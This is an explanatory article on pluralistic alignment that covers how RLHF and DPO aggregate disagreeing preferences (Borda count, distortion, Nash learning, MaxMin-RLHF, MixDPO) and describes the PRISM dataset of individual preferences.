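# Pluralistic alignment and few-shot preference optimisation: fitting language models to users who want different things

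## How language models learn preferences, and what it means to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is artificial intelligence research on how to serve people who want different things from the same system. It deals mostly with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After a model has learned from a very large amount of text, its developers tune it on people's judgements about which answers are better. The standard methods combine those judgements into a single measure of quality, while pluralistic methods aim to represent the disagreement among the judges.

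Suppose two customers ask a chatbot how to sleep better. One wants a single sentence telling them to keep a regular bedtime, avoid late caffeine and make the bedroom dark and quiet. The other wants a plan with headings, things to try tonight, longer-term habits and a note on when to see a doctor. Both answers are accurate, but neither would satisfy the other customer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a similar pair of answers to show how chatbot style has changed since early models, which typically gave the short one. Lambert explains that average users often like longer, more complete answers, and that developers train models to match the average of many labellers. The models therefore grow wordier, and the customer who wanted one sentence gets the plan too.

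### Preference pairs and the reward model

This training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. Paid workers supply most of these labels for the best-known models. Applications also collect them from users, for instance when ChatGPT shows someone two answers side by side to choose between.

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their scores:

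$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, since the formula uses only the differences between scores.

A reward model is a program that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. They then adjust it to reduce a loss on each pair, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

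$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two. In the second case, training strongly raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

Now suppose 60 out of 100 labellers choose the sleep plan and 40 choose the single sentence. The average loss is lowest when the plan leads by $\log(60/40)$, about 0.41 points, which corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring it. The reward model can therefore record the size of the split quite accurately, but not who chose which response, because its score depends only on the prompt and the response. A hundred labellers who each picked the plan six times in ten would produce the same scores. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general criticism that methods that fit the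 "average" preference treat human variation as noise. When later training pursues higher scores, it favours the response most labellers chose, much as a vote would.

### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for people. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

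Left alone, this process goes wrong. A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data, and enough optimisation will find strange text that scores well and pleases nobody. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the language model as it was before preference training, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

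Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to its own responses have drifted from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty also helps to stop the model from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer, which matters where tastes differ.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. Take the probability that the reference model gives each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the total comes to one. Solving that for the reward gives

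$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is far too expensive. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The awkward term cancels. What is left is a loss that developers can compute from two language models and a preference pair:

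$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, which is higher the more tuning has raised a response's probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one gives only a 53% predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. Reaching 90% requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, or about 25% per token over a response of a hundred tokens.

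In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. According to Lambert, the first widely noticed DPO models came only in late 2023, after developers discovered that it needed a lower learning rate. Preference training is now one stage alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it still has no variable for which user is expressing the preference.

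### What each customer signal leaves out

A customer signal is anything a user says or does that a developer can use to infer the user's preferences. Preference pairs are the best studied, but ratings, thumbs-up clicks, edits, past texts, chats and plain instructions also count. All these signals are incomplete in ways that affect what a personalised model can learn.

A comparison gives the direction of a preference without its strength. Labellers often mark strength too, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce their marks to chosen and rejected. Meta used the extra information in training Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, think the field needs the information it is discarding. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one,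 and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost identical, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements equal importance. They prove that no algorithm using only chosen-or-rejected labels, however many, can always pick the model its developer would most prefer.

Their remedy was to ask people how much they would pay to swap the worse response for the better one. Five labellers gave figures for over 25,000 pairs, and reported that giving a figure took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing a response. Models trained on the figures predicted held-out valuations with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices. This is decent evidence that people can consistently express how strongly they prefer one response, but weaker evidence about how to handle disagreement between people. The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, and nobody actually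 paid. The procedure also divides each labeller's figures by their spread, which erases any difference between a labeller who cares a great deal about everything and one who hardly cares at all.

The number of comparisons each person makes also matters. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that, when users differ and each supplies only one comparison, nobody can recover the population's average utility, however many users take part. Recovering it requires repeated comparisons from the same people, which platforms find hard to collect.

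People use rating scales differently, which limits the extra information that ratings seem to offer over comparisons. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models each user as having a private threshold. A user gives two answers different ratings only if the user's threshold falls between the two, so a developer may need many ratings to find someone who can tell the answers apart. A thumbs-up provides even less information, because it records approval of one response and nothing about the alternatives.

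Complaints that users make in chats can be used to train language models. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, receives "YES, water is wet", and objects, "I said YES or NO only." The method compares the probability of each token in the first answer with and without the objection in the model's context, and uses the difference as a training signal. Such signals are plentiful and require no extra effort from users, but it is less clear how much models can learn from them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, mined two large collections of chat logs and found that using the content of users' feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. It is also impossible to tell from the objection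 alone whether the user will want one-word answers in later chats.

Behaviour is the most misleading signal of what users want. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that personalises on the learner's behaviour will give them, while one that aims at learning might give hints. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their conduct suggests, and in this case the two differ. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that "engagement is not necessarily endorsement". They add that raters cannot choose a view they are never offered, so even a very diverse group can produce a narrow dataset.

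The remaining signals are also incomplete. When a customer edits the model's text, the two versions form a preference pair, but the edit doesn't show why the customer made the change. Past texts show how a person writes, which may not be how that person likes to be written to. An instruction such as "be brief" covers only what the customer thought to mention.

### Learning from a few examples, and judging the result

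A single user won't label ten thousand preference pairs, so most personalisation methods are few-shot: they adapt to a new user or group from a handful of examples. The simplest methods put the examples in the prompt and don't change the model's parameters. Others retrain the model. Ziems and colleagues describe one of these, DITTO, which needs fewer than ten samples of a person's own writing. It creates preference pairs by labelling the person's text as preferred and the model's attempts as rejected, so nobody has to compare responses.

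Meta-learning does the compute-heavy training in advance. Developers train the model on many users, treating each user as a small exercise in which the model sees five of that person's choices and predicts the sixth. After enough exercises, the model should be able to adapt to a new user immediately from five choices. It may adapt poorly if the new user doesn't resemble the people in the training data.

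Researchers usually report success as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or an AI judge prefer a method's response to a baseline's. DITTO, for example, raised win rates by an average of 19% over few-shot prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, on tasks such as emails and blog posts. A win rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whose preferences a method satisfies. If 60% of customers like detail, a method can reach a 60% win rate by pleasing all of them and none of the others.

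An AI judge is a language model that receives a prompt, two responses and instructions for choosing between them. It is much cheaper than a panel of people. One widely copied set of instructions, from the benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length or the order of the answers sway it. Judges have favoured long answers often enough that some benchmarks now correct for length. For the customer who wanted one sentence about sleep, the instructions themselves favour the wrong answer because they reward depth and detail. A test of personalisation has to tell the judge what the particular customer likes, and the quality of that description limits the quality of the test.

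### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of "serving people who disagree". Wu and Bodhwani's question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose 50% of residents would expand them broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions, and 20% would keep access as it is.

Under Overton pluralism, one answer presents the range of reasonable views, so the reply sets out all three positions whoever is asking. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Somebody must decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance. Researchers can check how many of the views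 people hold appear in the answer, and whether it includes any that nobody holds.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective or for a specified user. A steerable model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility argues consistently from that priority, perhaps for expansion with exemptions. The danger is caricature, because a model given a group's name may change its answer a great deal without getting closer to what the group's members think. A fair test therefore compares the steered answer with independent evidence of those members' views. It should also include questions on which groups barely differ, where a faithful model should barely change its answer.

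A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a given population does. Asked the question a thousand times, it would favour broad expansion in about 500 replies, exemptions in 300 and the present rules in 200. This suits researchers who want to pilot a survey or simulate a public. However, the model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion, unless someone filters them out. A single overall score can also hide the loss of a minority view. If the true shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the probability but omits a view that one person in ten holds.

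The right form depends on the question. With the sleep advice, a distributional model would give the plan to a random 60% of customers and the single sentence to the rest. Only 52% would get the version they wanted, compared with 60% if everyone got the plan. An Overton answer containing both versions does not help someone who asked for brevity. Steering is the right form for matters of personal taste, but steering each customer towards their existing opinion on a contested public question is much harder to defend.

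### Whose preferences define success

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism must state whose preferences define success, as well as which form of pluralism is meant. These could be the preferences of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by attributes such as age or religion. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

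Personalisation fits awkwardly into this scheme. Ziems and colleagues count it as steerable pluralism, since the model steers towards one person's values. Wu and Bodhwani call it a neighbouring problem, and their view is stronger with regard to evidence, because success at one task doesn't establish success at the other. A chatbot could correctly predict the tastes of all its subscribers, but if they are mostly young and urban, this wouldn't show whether it can represent the disagreements of their whole country. A model that matches national opinion perfectly may also be useless at predicting what a particular customer wants.

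The survey covers work public by October 14, 2026. Of 70 works on pluralistic alignment or close to it, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to measure against. Some did so more than once, which gives 38 entries:

| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
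| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Research concentrates on steering and on matching distributions, most often for countries. All four Overton entries use a whole population, so none tests whether an answer covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. The peer-reviewed works show the same pattern. The counts depend on one set of coding decisions that no second coder checked, and they cover only the papers this search found. They also leave out most research on individuals. The table excludes PRISM, a dataset of feedback linked to individual participants, and PERSONA, which simulates 1,500 users, because neither by itself establishes what any population, country or subgroup prefers.

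## Standard preference training as a vote: what one averaged reward model does

Training on preference pairs usually means pooling everyone's choices and fitting one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that model learns when labellers disagree. Their central idea is hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model.

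In one hypothetical example, a company's chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, and some of those answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and prefer answers about other things, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a moment's reading, but a poorer student may never find out how to afford college.

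Income is the hidden context in this case, because it explains the choices but the reward model receives only questions and answers. Labelling instructions can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labellers picked the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. If a developer merges the halves without marking them, the reward model doesn't receive the instruction behind each choice.

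### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that credits a candidate for every rival a voter places below it. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. With $m$ responses, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share of wins against the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

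If labellers compare every pair of responses equally often, response $a$ provably gets a higher learned score than response $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

The proof is short. Training settles when no small change to a response's score would reduce the loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, that happens when

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

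The left side adds up the wins that the reward model predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up $a$'s actual wins. Suppose $a$ has more actual wins than $b$ but its score is no higher. The reward model would then predict no more wins for $a$ than for $b$, which contradicts the equation. So the response with more wins must have the higher score.

A small example shows what goes missing. Suppose 80% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model puts it ahead by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39 points. But B is better on average:

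$$A: 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.48 \qquad B: 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

If the model switched from A to B, each member of the majority would lose 0.1 and each member of the minority would gain 0.9, but each person's preference counts as one vote in the comparisons.

With two responses, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, but with three or more it can rank another response above the one most labellers like best. Suppose 100 labellers compare three answers about sleep: a long plan, a short list and a single sentence. Sixty like the plan best, then the list, then the sentence. Forty like the list best, then the sentence, then the plan. The plan beats each of the others 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons on average. The list loses to the plan 40 to 60 but beats the sentence 100 to 0, so it averages 70%, and the reward model scores it highest.

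*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason chatbots can come across as "the safe average", apart from any safety training, since Borda favours answers that few people dislike. This isn't obviously a fault, because if these hundred people must all get the same answer, the list may well be the best one. Developers who would rather follow the majority can reweight the Bradley–Terry loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that this makes the result respect head-to-head majorities. It also cites a finding that ordinary RLHF already respects these majorities when a single person labels each pair.

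Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks responses correctly by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because information about the grant matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. They also prove that without such a condition, anonymous comparisons may never reveal the ranking by average utility. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's valuation of a response with its rank among the available responses, so very strong feelings count for less. Siththaranjan and colleagues see some benefit in this, since a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could be quite dangerous.

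### Why a labeller might lie

Voters in a Borda election can gain by misreporting their preferences, and so can labellers. In the sleep example, the sixty people who like the plan best don't get it if they answer honestly. But if more than twenty of them pretend to prefer the sentence to the list, the list's average share of wins falls below 60% and the plan comes first, although the comparison they lied about didn't involve the plan.

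Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that newer methods designed for labellers who disagree can also be manipulated. With one of these methods, a single dishonest labeller can destroy nearly all the benefit to the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

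A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both can turn out terribly for everyone else.

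Their compromise is to estimate each labeller's reward function separately and take the median along every dimension, with an allowance for uncertainty, because exaggerating doesn't move a median much. Under some restrictive assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons, and the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons both grow. But the developer needs many comparisons from each labeller and has to know who made each one. It is also unclear how much lying there is to prevent, since the proofs concern what labellers could do, and a paid worker who doesn't care how the chatbot turns out has little reason to lie.

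### Distortion: how much average utility the vote can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the damage. They compare the average utility of the best possible policy with that of the policy a training method produces, given unlimited data, and define distortion as the worst such ratio over all possible populations:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility after training}}$$

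A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example with A and B, a model that always gives A has a distortion of 0.58/0.48, or about 1.21.

In this setup, each user gives every response $x$ a utility $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley–Terry model, choosing $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose the response they value more. It is different from the drift penalty in RLHF, which is also written $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

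Inconsistent choices are useful because people who barely care choose almost at random, so the size of a split partly reflects how strongly people feel. With $\beta$ at 5, the 80% who slightly prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, while the 20% who strongly prefer B pick it 99% of the time. A therefore gets about half of all choices, rather than the 80% it would get if everyone always picked the option they preferred.

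The information is incomplete, though, because the logistic curve flattens out. At $\beta = 5$, a user who cares a hundred times as much shifts the odds of a choice away from even by only about forty times as much. Gölz and colleagues build their worst case on this. Suppose about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50. A method that gets one comparison from each user can't tell the special response from the others, although its average utility is about two and a half times as high. If there are many responses, a guess will nearly always miss it. No method can therefore guarantee a distortion below

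$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.53 at $\beta = 5$.

RLHF's distortion is higher than this minimum. If nothing limits how far the tuned model can drift from its reference model, the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about twice the minimum. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

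In the exponential case, nearly all the comparisons involve one popular response, $c$, so the scores of two other responses, $a$ and $b$, mostly depend on how each compares with $c$. A tiny minority that loves $b$ can raise $b$'s score above $a$'s, even though $a$ is far better on average. This would do no harm if the tuned model could answer $c$. But if the reference model almost never gives $c$, the limit on drift from that model prevents this, and the tuned model learns to answer $b$.

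### Nash learning from human feedback

One method does reach the minimum. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace individual scores with a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. This model can represent circular preferences, which no set of scores can represent. In a circular preference, the population prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

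One approach is to train a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. During training, the language model writes one response, and a blend of its current and original versions writes a rival. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the first response wins.

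Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference between RLHF and the Nash policy with three types of user in nearly equal numbers. Their combined preferences form a cycle, in which a majority prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. RLHF always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the mix of users can switch it to another. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and these proportions change smoothly with the mix of users.

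Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has exactly the minimum distortion, whichever pairs labellers compare and however tight the limit on drift. It trains a policy that people prefer at least half the time to any other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so its own average utility can't be too far below the highest.

This is a stronger guarantee than RLHF offers, but minorities may benefit little from it. Nash learning mixes answers only when no answer beats every other head to head. In the sleep example, it always gives the plan, which forty of the hundred labellers like least, whereas the Borda count chooses the list. When everyone in the first example chooses consistently, Nash learning picks A, as RLHF does.

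The distortion results are also worst cases, and their assumptions may not hold in practice. The analysis assumes that all users share one $\beta$ and treats one prompt at a time. The exponential result for RLHF requires labellers to compare a mix of responses very different from the reference model's. Developers often collect comparisons on their own model's responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave the true distortion open for that case. A high average utility can also leave a few users with nothing of value.

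The limit of one comparison per user matters a great deal because, with several, a method could in principle use the pattern of each person's answers. The minimum then holds only for methods that avoid favouring a response that loses to all the others, though these include both RLHF and Nash learning. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* proves that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to detect. Making the gap ten times smaller adds a fixed number of repeats, and one algorithm needs only a constant number on average. But the proof treats repeated answers as independent, and someone who gets the same question five times will probably repeat their first answer. Votes per user are also few in practice. An early dataset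 from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

Response times might supply the missing information more easily, because people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes a way to use them to recover the average preference of an anonymous, mixed group of labellers.

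### Distributional preference learning

Developers can also keep one model and try to learn more from the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simplest version the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The loss on a preference pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2 + s_r^2}}\right)$$

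where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and $c$ and $r$ again mark the chosen and rejected responses. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. A wide range marks a response on which labellers disagree.

On the HH-RLHF dataset, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in the bell-curve version's scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half. When the halves were merged, the share fell to 53%, so the method had detected the hidden context without any labels for it.

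They also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. The version with a fixed set of scores did worse, at 32.1%, when they used its average score. When they instead judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%. This method picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. These results are good evidence about reward models choosing between ready-made answers, but less direct evidence about a chatbot trained with them.

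Such caution makes sense for safety but less for taste. Scoring answers by their worst reception penalises answers that divide people, so the long sleep plan and the single sentence could both lose to something bland. The method also can't determine both the lead and the spread from one pair's win rate. If A beats B 80% of the time, a lead of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 fits the data as well as a lead of 8.4 with a spread of 10. Only comparisons with other responses can help to tell these two cases apart.

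### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to protect the worst-off group directly. They first prove that a single reward model must serve a group with distinctive preferences less well than a model of its own could. Their lower bound on the shortfall is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $\eta$ is its share of the population, so the guaranteed loss is greatest for small groups with unusual preferences.

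The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its own labellers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Reinforcement learning then trains one language model, and each step updates it to raise the score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

In a small test on film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy test because a review can easily be both positive and short. Satisfying one group that wants long reviews and another that wants short ones would be much harder.

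A larger test used a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the labellers. With groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, this fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. Across three pairs of opposing tastes, language models trained on such lopsided data had win rates of 45–46% against the untuned model when judged by the minority's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF reached 56–60%.

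That comparison overstates the advantage, because the clustering experiment used groups of equal size. A single reward model trained on equal groups had win rates of 52–54% with the same users, so the real advantage is nearer two to eight points. The win rates also come from GPT-4's judgments on only 50 prompts, so eight points is about four answers.

Preference pairs alone also can't identify the worst-off group. They fix only the differences between scores within a reward model, so they can't establish that one group's score of 3 is worse than another's score of 4. Developers need a further convention to compare groups. If they use many clusters, a very small group with unusual tastes could steer the model for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

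### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, focus on strength of preference. Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every preference pair, which treats all labellers as equally decisive. MixDPO draws $\beta$ from a distribution, whose shape it learns during training, and averages over it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\right]$$

Here $\Delta r$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen response minus its value for the rejected one, as in DPO. Economists have used the same idea, called mixed logit, for decades to model choices such as how people travel to work. Imai and colleagues try two distribution families, LogNormal, which adds about 2% to training time, and Gamma, which adds about 10%.

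They trained two small models, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion, on three datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices from deliberately varied groups of people, while HH-RLHF comes from a narrower pool. The table gives win rates in per cent against a model that had no preference training, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, LogNormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
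|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The largest gain is 11.2 points, for Pythia on PRISM with the Gamma version. But the Gamma version loses 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF, which weakens the general claim that modelling strength needn't reduce overall performance. The LogNormal version is the safer choice because it matches or beats DPO in every row.

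These win rates show little about pluralism, because the judge did not rate answers on behalf of the people who gave the feedback. The preference margin is more relevant. It is the gap in log probability between the responses that people in a group chose and those they rejected. On PRISM, with Pythia, MixDPO raised the average margin across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment, as well as the overall average. That is encouraging, though a margin can also grow because the gap widens on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

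A deeper limitation is that $\beta$ is always positive. If the model ranks A above B, under MixDPO everyone prefers A, some strongly and some barely. It can only treat the 20% who would much rather have B as people who chose badly. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their method as a model of how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality.

### The same answer policy for everyone

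None of these remedies adapts to the person asking. A distributional reward model can show that customers disagree about the long sleep plan, but not which customers want it. MaxMin-RLHF works out which cluster each labeller belongs to, but the language model it trains doesn't use this information. Varying the model's answers at random doesn't help an individual either. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size, which gives minority tastes a share of the answers but doesn't direct those answers to the people who want them.

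*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much utility can be lost when one policy serves all users. Suppose half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Any policy that treats all users the same, random or not, has an average utility of 0.5. A policy that knows each user's type can reach 1.

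Their own method uses group memberships that a service might already know from a customer's account. It needs only one comparison per user and achieves Gölz and colleagues' minimum distortion for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring the outcome with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which means the best single policy for that group would have given its members 8% more utility than this method did and 28% more than Nash learning did.

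Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer. The gains also depend on how well group membership predicts taste. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it doesn't predict taste at all, no method can improve on the original worst-case bound. Their guarantee applies to each group's average, so a customer whose tastes differ from the rest of the group's may be no better off.

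## PRISM and Community Alignment: recording how real people disagree

Training a model to adapt its answers to the person asking requires data that record who chose which response. Many preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, don't record who made each choice. Two public datasets do: PRISM, which a team led from the University of Oxford released in 2024, and Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released in 2025.

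### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Another 33 country studies covered the rest of the world.

Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Each then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. They wrote their own prompts, and up to four models from a pool of 21 replied in 50 words or fewer. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the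 conversation, offering two replies at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed far more about whether it should be aligned with their values, with scores spread widely around an average of 54.

Different groups also raised somewhat different subjects. Kirk and colleagues estimated how identity characteristics changed the chance of raising each of 22 topics. About 11% of these effects were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds often asked the same things. One cluster of prompts asking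 whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Even when the question was the same, people differed in which replies they preferred.
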